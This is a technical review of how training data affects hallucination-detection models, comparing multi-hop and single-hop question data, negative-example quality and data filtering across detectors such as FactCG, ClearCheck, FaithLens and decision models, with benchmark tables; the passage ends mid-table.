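FactCG's way of reading long documents makes it harder for multi-hop reasoning, the skill it is supposed to learn, to improve its results. It splits each document into chunks of about 550 tokens (400 for RoBERTa), scores the claim against each chunk, and, like MiniCheck, keeps the highest score.

Suppose the biography of Keleş is in one chunk and the passage about Gökçek is in another. A detector that requires both hops will reject the claim in both chunks and wrongly flag it as unsupported. A detector that checks only for a mayor named Gökçek will correctly accept it. Multi-hop training can help here only if all the evidence lies within a few hundred words. The benchmark's claims rarely depend on distant evidence, so splitting the context may have little effect on these scores, but it would matter a great deal for a context of twenty paragraphs like MuSiQue's.

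The pattern of gains across the eleven collections also suggests that FactCG learned something other than joining distant passages. DeBERTa's largest gain, 10.1 points, was on summaries of CNN articles, where RoBERTa gained 8.1 points and Flan-T5 only 0.2. This collection of 558 claims accounts for 30% of DeBERTa's average improvement. Hobbs and Hinson describe the task as checking summaries of several sentences against full-length articles. Such a summary contains many explicit statements, any of which can be wrong, so practice at checking every part of a claim would help even if each part took only one hop.

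### Deleting one needed sentence

Lei and colleagues also tested directly whether their detector uses all the evidence, using a variation of the disconnected-reasoning test for question answering models. They took supported claims from WiCE, the smallest collection in the benchmark, whose annotators had marked which sentences support each claim. They kept the claims that need at least two sentences together. For each claim, they made a second version of the document without one of those sentences. If a claim had several alternative sets of evidence, they made every set incomplete.

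A detector should accept the claim when given the full document and reject it when given the damaged one. Accuracy in the table is the share of all claims for which it does both. Precision is the share of claims accepted with the full document that the detector then rejects with the damaged one. Lei and colleagues don't list the share of all claims that the detector accepts with the full document, but it equals accuracy divided by precision.

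| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Supported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 13.85% | 18.22% | 76% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24.42% | 34.32% | 71% |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24.42% | 54.04% | 45% |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 26.54% | 37.81% | 70% |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 33.85% | 44.78% | 76% |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 28.85% | 37.04% | 78% |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32.31% | 45.53% | 71% |

The RoBERTa version of FactCG has by far the best precision, but it accepts only 45% of the supported claims, compared with 71% for MiniCheck. It became stricter with both damaged and undamaged documents, and the number of claims it judged correctly in both cases did not change, so its higher precision does not indicate better reasoning. The threshold may be partly responsible for the strictness, because Lei and colleagues used the one they had tuned for WiCE.

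DeBERTa's improvement is more convincing. FactCG accepts more of the supported claims than MiniCheck does, but slightly fewer after the deletion (42% of all claims, compared with MiniCheck's 44%). A detector that had only become more lenient would have accepted more claims after the deletion too. Flan-T5 falls in between, with somewhat higher accuracy and a lower acceptance rate. The published percentages all fit a test of 520 pairs, so DeBERTa got 38 more pairs right and Flan-T5 got 18 more, again from a single training run.

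When a necessary sentence is removed from the document, even the DeBERTa version still approves more than half of the claims it had accepted. The test also doesn't show that its improvement came from multi-hop reasoning. Two sentences in a document may support separate parts of a claim without needing to be linked. The documents with a sentence removed also resemble FactCG's own negative examples, which lack one needed fact, so the detector was trained on very similar cases.

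Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, show how much the negatives matter. They trained detectors to label scientific claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and changed only how they made the negatives, the examples that lacked enough evidence. A DeBERTa model trained on negatives with a placeholder instead of evidence learned to recognise placeholders perfectly, but failed on all 54 test cases with relevant but insufficient evidence, mostly by calling the claim supported. When the negatives contained text that shared many words with the claim but didn't settle it, the model caught 69% of these cases. With a mixture of five kinds of negative, it caught 92%.

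They repeated part of the experiment on HoVer, a set of claims that require evidence from several Wikipedia articles. A detector trained with placeholder negatives scored an F1 of 1 on placeholders but 0 on claims with one necessary fact missing, even though its training claims were multi-hop.

The same thing happened to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a relative of the model behind Osiris. Without any fine-tuning, it had an F1 of 0.79 on the difficult scientific cases. Fine-tuning on placeholder negatives reduced this to 0.05, and fine-tuning on difficult negatives raised it to 0.83. Bad negatives can destroy an ability a language model already has. FactCG's deletions and MuSiQue's contrast questions are much better negatives than placeholders, and their quality may explain more of FactCG's gain than the hops do.

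### ClearCheck and harder claims

LLM-AggreFact is not a demanding test of multi-step checking, so FactCG's modest gains on it could understate the benefit of multi-hop data. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) includes two harder benchmarks, HoVer and CoverBench. HoVer extends questions from HotpotQA into claims with two, three or four hops. CoverBench collects complex claims from nine datasets, some of them about financial tables or structured data files.

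They first cleaned the tests, removing 159 of the 1,749 examples as ambiguous and correcting 117 that they judged mislabelled. These changes moved MiniCheck from second to fifth place among nine detectors, so small differences between detectors on the uncleaned versions may be unreliable.

Seo and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 57,000 examples from ANLI, a natural language inference dataset written to be difficult for language models. They trained a second copy, which they named ClearCheck, on the same examples plus 25,200 synthetic multi-hop ones.

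To make a multi-hop example, a larger language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, writes a question about it and searches for the answer in another article. For example, it might take the fact that computers can execute programs from an article on computers, write a question about what a computer program is, and find the answer in the article on computer programs. Repeating this produces a list of facts with their source documents, and the model combines the facts into a statement. To make negative examples, Seo and colleagues either removed some of the documents at random or changed a detail in the statement. The table gives macro-F1.

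| Training data | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | CoverBench | HoVer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI | 80.8 | 86.5 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| ANLI and multi-hop (ClearCheck) | 81.1 | 87.5 | 66.0 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Gain | 0.3 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

The multi-hop examples helped with claims that take several steps to check but made almost no difference to ordinary ones. Shan and colleagues expected a broader benefit, since learning to check each inference should also help with the everyday output in LLM-AggreFact. Lei and colleagues found that about half of the RAGTruth claims in that dataset contain more than one connected fact, so checking each inference could have helped there too.

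The CoverBench result suggests that some of what ClearCheck learned transfers beyond encyclopedia articles. The training examples came from Wikipedia, as HoVer's do, but the gain on CoverBench, which includes tables and specialised documents, was larger than the gain on HoVer.

Both benchmarks are small after cleaning, with 281 claims from HoVer and 238 from CoverBench, so the gains amount to roughly 15 and 18 claims. In an appendix, Seo and colleagues also give ClearCheck different scores on what appear to be the same examples, about 84 on HoVer and 68 or 69 on CoverBench. The gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

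### More hops or more data

ClearCheck had 44% more training examples than the detector it was compared with, and Seo and colleagues didn't train a third detector with 25,200 extra single-hop examples as a control. They could easily have generated those examples by stopping their procedure after the first article, which would have kept the style, source and kinds of negative examples the same. FactCG lacks this control too, because its models without multi-hop data had fewer training examples.

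Matching the number of training examples can change the conclusion. In *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carefully selected chains of facts from legal contracts and turned them into 80,000 training questions. Fine-tuning on these raised a model's F1 on contract question answering from 21.7 to 38.6. But when they trained on 18,000 questions from either carefully chosen or random chains, the results were indistinguishable. The careful method helped because it yielded 4.4 times as many usable questions. On HotpotQA, the benefit was only about half a point.

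Seo and colleagues also trained ClearCheck, unlike FactCG, on two responses to each example: a direct verdict and a written chain of reasoning that ends in a verdict. This difference may be just as important. When they left out the reasoning, most of the benefit disappeared. The table shows overall macro-F1 when the detector gives its verdict directly.

| Training responses | ANLI | ANLI and multi-hop |
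|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | not reported | 80.9 |
| Verdicts and written reasoning | 81.1 | 83.8 |

The detector trained on multi-hop examples with verdicts only did no better than the one trained on ANLI with reasoning. The multi-hop data may therefore need worked solutions to help much, which fits the earlier point that a single label doesn't identify the step that failed. The missing score, for ANLI with verdicts only, would settle this. If it were 78, multi-hop examples would add about 3 points with or without reasoning, and the reasoning would be a separate benefit. If it were 81, multi-hop examples would add nothing without the reasoning.

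A later retest of several detectors on the cleaned benchmarks, in *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025), supports a similar point about FactCG. On HoVer, FactCG had a macro-F1 of 73.1, about the same as AlignScore (73.3) and a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck (74.9), while ClearCheck scored 80.3. One would expect FactCG to do especially well on HoVer, because it had trained on thousands of claims from HotpotQA, the dataset HoVer grew out of. Its small size and the cutting of documents into chunks are two possible reasons it didn't.

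Si and colleagues also trained their own 8-billion-parameter detector on FactCG's data. Ordinary fine-tuning on all 52,000 examples gave an average macro-F1 of 79.1 over the twelve test collections. Fine-tuning on a filtered selection that left out the multi-hop claims, with written reasoning and explanations, gave 82.6. Reinforcement learning on the multi-hop claims then raised the average to 86.4, and the finished detector scored 82.9 on HoVer. So the same multi-hop claims can be more useful to a larger model trained in a different way. But the last stage introduced the multi-hop claims and reinforcement learning together, and they didn't try that stage with single-hop claims.

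### Accuracy by number of hops

If detectors have trouble with chains, their accuracy should fall as chains get longer. HoVer's creators sorted its claims into three groups by number of hops, so the dataset can be used to check this. *Enhancing Multi-Hop Fact Verification with Structured Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Models* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares eight systems on these groups. The table shows the accuracy of four of them.

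| System | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS, a prompted language model that splits claims | 70.4% | 68.3% | 67.3% |
| DeBERTa, reading plain text | 72.9% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| SaGP, which arranges the evidence as a graph | 77.9% | 76.8% | 76.0% |
| LLM-SKAN, the researchers' own system | 79.9% | 78.2% | 78.0% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.2 to 3.1 points between two and four hops across all eight systems. Some of the drop could be due to having less training data, because HoVer has 9,052 two-hop training claims and only 3,035 with four hops. Cao and colleagues also report accuracy on single-hop claims from another dataset, FEVER, but those claims have three possible labels instead of two, so the scores aren't comparable.

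The decline is surprisingly small. In the earlier calculation, a detector that checks only one hop drops from 75% on two-hop claims to 62.5% on four-hop claims, and one that checks every hop but makes frequent mistakes would also become less accurate. Accuracy that stays between 67% and 80% at every chain length seems more likely to come from cues that don't depend on the chain, such as how well the claim's words match the evidence. HoVer's unsupported claims may also contain errors that are easy to spot without following the whole chain.

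However, the extra evidence does seem to matter. In *Reasoning Paths as Signals* (2025), a system that searches for its own evidence did best on two-, three- and four-hop HoVer claims when it retrieved as many hops of evidence as the claim had. With fewer hops, it missed evidence, and with more, it brought in distracting text.

The newest models still have trouble with long chains in question answering. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six laboratories on questions designed to need two to five linked look-ups. With no irrelevant material present, all six answered every two-hop question correctly, and accuracy was generally lowest at four and five hops. The hop counts are only what the designers intended, since they didn't prove that a model couldn't answer from fewer documents. HoVer's labels have the same uncertainty.

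None of these studies varied the number of hops in a detector's training data while keeping the number of examples the same. Researchers could do this with HoVer by drawing 3,035 training claims from each of its two-, three- and four-hop groups, training a detector on each set, and testing all three detectors on claims of every length. If practice with long chains teaches a detector to check each step, the one trained on four-hop claims should have its clearest advantage on four-hop claims and lose little on two-hop ones.

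## What detectors learn from single-hop questions and from other data

Multi-hop questions may teach a detector to check evidence, but some detectors trained without them also do well on unfamiliar kinds of output, so other features of the training data must matter too. The main candidates are how realistic the errors are and how varied and numerous the examples are.

### Real mistakes about single passages

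Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built PsiloQA, a training set of 63,792 examples in 14 languages. Each example starts from one Wikipedia passage:

1. GPT-4o reads the passage and writes an easy, a medium and a hard question, each with a correct answer.
2. Another language model, one of 24, answers the question without seeing the passage. It has to rely on memory and often gets the answer wrong.
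3. GPT-4o compares this answer with the passage and marks any words that contradict it or add something new.
4. Automatic filters remove refusals and questions that are subjective or unclear.

The questions are about as simple as SQuAD's. GPT-4o was prompted to write questions that need no reasoning and can be answered from the facts in the passage. One easy question is "When was Lillian Richter born?" The passage opens with her name and the dates 1915–2000, but the model that answered from memory wrote 1932. A question labelled "hard" asks which company the film director Albert Herman mainly worked for. One sentence of the passage names Producers Releasing Corporation, but the model made up a company called "Albert Herman & Cie". That question is hard for a model without the passage, but checking the answer against the passage takes only one hop.

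Language models made these errors on their own. The same models also wrote the correct answers, so a detector can't separate errors from correct answers by their author, as it might with Osiris's training data. GPT-4o's marking seems fairly reliable. Three people marked 100 English examples by hand, and their combined marks overlapped with GPT-4o's by 71%, compared with 77% between pairs of annotators.

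To test transfer, Rykov and colleagues trained mmBERT, a text classifier with 307 million parameters, on the English part of PsiloQA, the question answering part of RAGTruth, or both. They tested it on three other datasets. Mu-SHROOM contains answers by 38 language models, HalluEntity contains 157 biographies by ChatGPT, and FAVA-Bench contains responses to general requests. The labels in the last two mark factual errors rather than unsupported statements.

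The first number in each cell is the overlap between the characters the detector flagged and those marked in the dataset, as a percentage of all characters in either group. The second is average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

| Test set | Trained on RAGTruth questions | Trained on PsiloQA | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM (English) | 40.3 / 46.5 | 58.5 / 70.2 | 55.9 / 67.3 |
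| HalluEntity | 28.1 / 40.9 | 30.8 / 56.3 | 25.5 / 63.4 |
| FAVA-Bench | 14.5 / 18.6 | 14.3 / 23.1 | 14.9 / 17.4 |

Detectors trained on PsiloQA had higher average precision in all three tests than those trained on RAGTruth's questions, even though humans labelled RAGTruth. So what a detector learns from single-hop questions can help it detect hallucinations in long biographies.

The biggest gain, on Mu-SHROOM, should be discounted somewhat. Rykov and colleagues chose their answering models from those used in Mu-SHROOM, so the detector had already seen errors by some of the same models. PsiloQA is also larger, with nearly 23,000 English examples by the paper's count (although the paper's breakdown by model adds up to about 11,700), compared with 5,034 in RAGTruth's question answering part. Rykov and colleagues accept that size may explain the advantage. About 80% of PsiloQA's answers contain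 a hallucination, against 29% of RAGTruth's, so training on PsiloQA could make a detector flag more text. The comparison also doesn't include a PsiloQA detector tested on RAGTruth.

None of the three tests requires a detector to combine passages, and no detector was trained on multi-hop questions. PsiloQA therefore shows that detectors can transfer usefully to ordinary output without training on multi-hop questions, but it leaves open whether such questions would have worked better.

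### Multi-hop questions with artificial errors

Unlike PsiloQA, HaluEval's question answering part has mostly multi-hop questions, and ChatGPT wrote its false answers on request. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) fine-tuned a version of DeBERTa on 21,000 HaluEval examples covering questions, dialogue and summaries. To see how much the detector relied on the evidence, the paper then removed it from the test examples without retraining the detector.

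| Task | F1 with the evidence | F1 without the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Dialogue | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.96 | 0.73 |

On question answering, the detector hardly needed the evidence. Chundru and Biswas suggest that it could recognize many false answers by an implausible name or number. The wording may also help, since ChatGPT wrote the false answers but not the correct ones. Either way, the detector did not have to check any inferences to classify answers to multi-hop questions.

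On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the same detector scored an AUROC of 0.515, which is close to chance. It labelled nearly every claim a hallucination. Unfamiliar vocabulary could explain much of this failure. When Chundru and Biswas fine-tuned models on 484 SciFact examples instead, DeBERTa reached only 0.582, while a model already trained on biomedical papers reached 0.808. The test has only 106 claims, so these figures are rough.

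Summarisation researchers have noticed a similar problem with artificial errors. According to *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025), false summaries made by imitating common types of error don't match the mistakes language models really make, and the mix of errors also differs between subjects. The paper uses a method similar to PsiloQA's, in which four language models write summaries and GPT-4o marks the unsupported parts.

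PsiloQA and HaluEval differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of realistic errors. But the HaluEval result fits Yang and colleagues' finding that better false answers can help a lot even when the questions stay the same.

### More examples, or better ones

Detectors trained on claims and documents give some idea of the effect of large, varied training sets. AlignScore, from 2023, is the extreme case. According to Si and colleagues, it was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven existing tasks, including natural language inference, question answering, fact verification and summarisation. Natural language inference is nearly the same task as checking a claim against evidence, so researchers could train hallucination detectors on data collected for other purposes.

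MiniCheck uses two methods to create training data specifically for fact-checking. In one, a language model starts from a claim and writes a document in which each of the claim's facts takes several sentences to check. In the other, the model starts from a document written by a person, generates claims about it and pairs them with portions of the document. MiniCheck also trains on part of ANLI, the difficult inference dataset that Seo and colleagues later used for ClearCheck.

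This makes MiniCheck an imperfect example of single-hop training. Its evidence usually comes from one document, but the detector often has to combine sentences, and Lei and colleagues count at least two connected facts in 29% of its synthetic claims. FactCG, which improves on MiniCheck, adds more complex claims to data that already include some.

Si and colleagues tested several detectors on the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and on HoVer, twelve datasets in all. The last detector in the table, FaithLens, is their own.

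| Detector | Parameters | Training examples | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 355 million | 4,700,000 | 75.6 |
| FactCG | 435 million | 52,000 | 78.2 |
| ClearCheck | 8 billion | 82,000 | 80.1 |
| MiniCheck | 7 billion | 35,000 | 80.7 |
| FaithLens | 8 billion | 28,000 | 86.4 |

AlignScore was trained on about 90 times as many examples as FactCG but scored lower. The whole difference comes from one collection, the summaries of CNN articles, where AlignScore scored 45.7 and FactCG 76.9. On the other eleven collections, both detectors average 78.3. Training on a large mixture of ordinary tasks can therefore work as well as training on a much smaller set with multi-hop claims for most of these tests, but it left AlignScore with a serious weakness on summaries of several sentences.

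MiniCheck and ClearCheck are similar in size and have similar averages on the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact (81.2 and 80.1, respectively). But ClearCheck does much better on HoVer's multi-hop claims, as its own training experiment would suggest.

FaithLens tests quality against quantity more directly, because Si and colleagues varied how they filtered the data. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write reasoning and an explanation for each of FactCG's ordinary training examples, then applied three filters. One removes examples where DeepSeek disagreed with the original label, and another removes explanations that don't help the model being trained to predict the right label.

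The third is for variety. They grouped the examples into ten clusters and took the most central example from each. A candidate stays in the training set only if showing it to the model makes the correct label more likely for at least half of those ten examples. This should favour candidates that help with several kinds of document over ones that help only with near-copies of themselves.

Without filtering, the average fell from 86.4 to 81.2, even though the detector had 52,000 examples instead of 28,000. Dropping only the label filter reduced the average to 83.5. Dropping only the variety filter reduced it to 85.0 and raised the standard deviation across the twelve collections from 4.6 to 6.4. Filtering thus added 5.2 points, about twice ClearCheck's overall gain from adding multi-hop examples, although the two experiments used different training methods. Correct labels seem to matter more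 than variety for the average, but variety helps prevent very poor results on any one kind of text.

More data can still help when there is little of it. Rykov and colleagues compared detectors trained on one language of PsiloQA with a single detector trained on all fourteen. For German, which has only about 1,500 examples, training on all the languages raised the overlap score on Mu-SHROOM from 38.4 to 64.1. For English, which has the most examples, the score went from 58.5 to 58.0, though the added examples were in other languages and may have been less useful than new English ones.

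### Turning claims into questions

Most of the detectors so far learn from questions rewritten as claims. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces RATE-FT, which instead starts with claims labelled true or false, writes a question about each, and trains the detector to answer the questions as well as judge the claims.

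Hallucination means something different here, because the detector gets no evidence and has to judge from memory whether a claim is factually correct. Qin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B write long responses to questions in 38 subject areas, then split the responses into simple claims and checked each one with Google Search. If a claim is true, the claim itself answers the added question. If it is false, the answer comes from the explanation of what the search found, so the detector also learns the correct fact.

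The table shows balanced accuracy on these claims, which come from a dataset called LongFact, and on claims from biographies.

| Training | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and labels | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| With explanations added | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| With explanations and questions added (RATE-FT) | 79.6% | 80.9% |

The questions added 2.1 points on LongFact and 1.5 on biographies. The LongFact test contains only about 270 claims, so 2.1 points is roughly six claims. The complete method also beat ordinary fine-tuning on three other models, by 2.6 to 3.2 points. This makes pure luck less likely, but those gains combine the effects of the explanations and the questions.

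Each question in RATE-FT asks about the key information in one simple claim, so answering it doesn't require a chain of reasoning. If the gain is real, it comes from practising the same facts in two forms. Multi-hop datasets also give a detector practice at answering questions, which is another benefit that could be mistaken for an effect of the hops. RATE-FT can't show how much this practice would help a detector that reads evidence, because a detector without evidence depends mostly on knowing the correct fact.

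### Mixing single-hop and multi-hop examples

No one seems to have varied the proportion of multi-hop questions in a detector's training data while keeping the total fixed. *ToolForge* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for a model that searches Wikipedia and answers questions, but the best mixture for answering questions may not be the best for detecting hallucinations.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,250 artificial conversations in which a model uses search tools, made from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They tried nine mixtures, with ratios of single-hop to multi-hop examples ranging from 9:1 to 1:9. They tested each version on NQ (general questions), Bamboogle (multi-hop questions) and four question sets of their own. For five of the mixtures, the table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The last column leaves out the most complex of their four sets,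 which takes several rounds of searching with several tools.

| Single-hop to multi-hop | NQ | Bamboogle | Average of six tests | Average without the most complex test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:1 | 30.3 | 48.0 | 49.5 | 44.0 |
| 7:3 | 29.9 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 38.5 |
| 5:5 | 29.6 | 48.0 | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| 3:7 | 30.6 | 49.6 | 44.4 | 42.8 |
| 1:9 | 29.7 | 45.6 | 44.1 | 43.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that mostly single-hop data with a little multi-hop data works best, and that too much multi-hop data does harm. The 9:1 mixture of single-hop to multi-hop data has the highest average, but most of its lead comes from the most complex test, where it scored 77.5% and the 1:9 mixture scored 48.5%. Without that test, their averages differ by only 0.7 points. On the two public tests in the table, the 3:7 mixture is slightly better than the 9:1 mixture.

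Surprisingly, the model with the fewest multi-hop examples, about 425, did best on the hardest multi-hop test. The scores also vary in ways that the proportions don't explain. For example, the 7:3 mixture did much worse on Bamboogle than the mixtures closest to it. Differences between training runs may account for several points, so the safest reading is that the proportion made little consistent difference. Every mixture included multi-hop examples, so the experiment can't show whether they are needed.

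*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to comparing questions for training a checker. It trained Llama-3.1-8B in three roles: answering a question from a set of documents, breaking that answer into small questions about its individual claims, and answering those questions from the documents without seeing the first answer. The model receives a penalty if any new answer differs from the original claim. The training uses questions and documents but no correct answers.

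Li and colleagues trained one version on 4,721 biomedical questions from BioASQ, which was not designed as a multi-hop dataset, and the other on 9,000 multi-hop questions, half from 2WikiMultihopQA and half from MuSiQue. They then tested both as judges of other models' answers on ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark that covers faithfulness to the documents as well as qualities such as completeness.

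| Training questions | All categories | Faithfulness, question answering | Faithfulness, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.7% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue | 51.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| BioASQ | 52.3% | 53.6% | 58.0% |

Training on the biomedical questions worked at least as well as training on the multi-hop ones, with about half as many examples. The BioASQ version also did well at answering multi-hop questions. When the models reasoned in writing first, it averaged 59.1% on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, compared with 57.8% for the version trained on questions from two of those datasets.

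This is some of the best evidence that checking can improve without multi-hop questions, because the model and the training method were the same. But BioASQ isn't a clean single-hop control. Each question comes with nine documents on average, so answering may involve combining several of them. The subject, document lengths and share of irrelevant documents also differ. Li and colleagues chose which saved version of each model to report by its average on the test benchmarks, which could hide small differences. Breaking each answer into separate questions also means the model practises simple checks even when the original question has several hops.

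### Trained detectors and general models

Small detectors have long competed with large general models that can be prompted to judge a claim. By the end of 2025, the best of each performed about equally well. The table shows some of Si and colleagues' macro-F1 scores and the cost of checking 1,200 examples.

| Model | Average of twelve collections | RAGTruth | HoVer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
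| FaithLens | 86.4 | 86.8 | 82.9 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 82.9 | $15.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 84.4 | 85.9 | 80.0 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 89.1 | 82.6 | $11.40 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80.7 | 86.9 | 74.9 | not given |
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 81.8 | 73.6 | $7.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 56.3 | 52.0 | 63.6 | not given |

FaithLens, which was trained on multi-hop claims, has the same score on HoVer as GPT-5.2, which had no special training as a detector. GPT-4.1 scores almost as well. The main use of multi-hop training data may therefore be to give a small, cheap model an ability that better general models already have. That is still valuable, since FaithLens costs less than a hundredth as much to run as GPT-5.2.

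Small detectors can also handle complex output without learning to follow chains. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, August 2026) describes a system that splits a response into simple claims and checks each with a compact inference model. The system flags the response if any claim clearly contradicts the source. It beat methods with similar computing needs on three of four benchmarks, although splitting has the weaknesses described earlier when a claim leaves out a fact.

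Decision models, a new kind of competitor, appeared soon afterwards. They choose between fixed answers, such as yes and no, and give a probability for each instead of writing text. They are built for decisions in general, not only for detecting hallucinations. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) dates the announcement of Jev, an early example from the company TypeSafe, to 15 September 2026.

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's general model, on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Of these, 943 contain hallucinations, the same number as in the earlier estimate for Osiris's test. The table includes the two best decision models.

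| Model | Hallucinations caught | Supported responses wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% | $10.97 |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% | $0.22 |

GPT-6 Sol catches about as many hallucinations as Osiris-7B but flags far fewer supported responses, so its precision works out to 64%, compared with 37% for Osiris. Anyone who wants high recall on this kind of output can now use a general model instead, though at a higher price.

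A detector trained on the right data can still beat both kinds of model. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on RAGTruth's own training set, and it had a balanced accuracy of about 88% on nearly the same responses, though its training data was very similar to those responses. GPT-6 Sol also gave its verdicts without an explanation, and it might have done better with a prompt that asked it to reason.

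Prompt wording can matter as much as the choice of model. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested Jev on six hallucination benchmarks without training it further and found a median AUROC of 0.823. On RAGTruth, replacing a general question with one about faithfulness to the source raised its AUROC from 0.788 to 0.880. Whether a trained detector outperforms a prompted model can therefore depend on the prompt.

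The role of multi-hop data in these models is unclear. According to *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), Jev's weights and training recipe are not public. The paper describes an open alternative, which fine-tunes existing language models on 261,561 decision questions from public datasets and artificial examples. One of the resulting models beat Jev by 8.9 points. This suggests that broad supervised training is a good way to make a general judge, but it doesn't show how much the multi-hop questions contributed.

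Decision models are weaker at detecting errors in reasoning. Liu and colleagues also tested them on documents that contradict themselves and on step-by-step answers with contradictory steps. The best decision model reached a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 77.1% for GPT-6 Sol, and Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in the step-by-step answers. Finding such errors requires comparing statements within a response, while multi-hop questions require joining pieces of evidence. The tasks differ, but both require a model to track how several statements fit together. Training on multi-hop examples might therefore help here, where there is more room for improvement than on RAGTruth.

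## Transfer between question datasets in detectors that read a model's internal states

The fine-tuning studies rarely trained the same detector separately on single-hop and multi-hop questions, but researchers who work with probes do this routinely. Probes take so little compute to train that researchers can fit one to each of several datasets, commonly SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and test it on all the others. Most of these studies define a hallucination as a wrong answer, with or without evidence, so their results apply only indirectly to unsupported output.

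### Training a probe and reading a transfer matrix

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, followed a typical procedure:

1. They gave a language model up to 10,000 questions from a dataset and let it answer freely.
2. They labelled each answer correct or wrong, usually by checking whether the reference answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative.
3. They recorded the hidden state, **h**, at one layer and one token.
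4. They fitted a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, so that 1/(1 + e^−(**w**·**h** + *b*)) gives the probability of an error.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on which token's hidden state it reads. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the best token is "Hartford". On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the last token of the response to the answer itself raised its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

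Training a probe changes only **w** and *b*, not the language model, so multi-hop questions can't teach the model to follow a chain of evidence. They can only help the probe find signs of a broken chain that the hidden states already contain. Fine-tuning could in principle teach the model a new skill, so multi-hop questions might still be better for a fine-tuned detector like Osiris even if they are no better for probes.

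A transfer matrix has a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset. The AUROCs in this one are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on HotpotQA | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| HotpotQA | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

The diagonal, from 0.88 to 0.86, shows how well each probe does on new questions from its own dataset, and the other cells show how well it transfers to a different one. In the TriviaQA column, the probe trained on HotpotQA scores 0.74 and the one trained on SQuAD scores 0.70, so HotpotQA transfers better to TriviaQA.

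Row averages can mislead when they leave out the diagonal, because each row then omits a different test. In this example, the detector trained on SQuAD averages 0.775 and the one trained on HotpotQA averages 0.75, although the HotpotQA detector did better on the one test they share. Only the SQuAD detector's average includes the HotpotQA test, which is the easiest.

### Ten datasets with little in common

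Orgad and colleagues built matrices of transfer scores for four language models and ten datasets, which included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but they can overstate transfer because each is the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. A probe that ranked the answers backwards would count as transferring, even though it would flag the wrong answers in practice.

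They also compared the probes with a baseline that needs no training: the lowest score the model gave to any token in its exact answer, a rough measure of its confidence. On unfamiliar datasets, the probes rarely had a higher AUROC than this baseline.

The exceptions were datasets that require similar skills. One group was TriviaQA, HotpotQA without its paragraphs, and a set of questions about who played which character in a film. All three require the model to answer from memory. The film questions take one hop and HotpotQA's mostly take two, yet probes transferred between them. If failed multi-hop reasoning left a distinctive trace in the hidden states, probes would probably not have transferred between HotpotQA and the other two datasets.

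### Predicting errors before there is an answer

Orgad and colleagues also tested HotpotQA with its paragraphs as a separate dataset. The table compares probes that read the end of the question, before the model has written anything, with probes that read the last token of the exact answer. Each probe's training and test questions come from the same version of HotpotQA.

| Model | No paragraphs, before the answer | No paragraphs, at the answer | With paragraphs, before the answer | With paragraphs, at the answer |
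|---|---|---|---|---|
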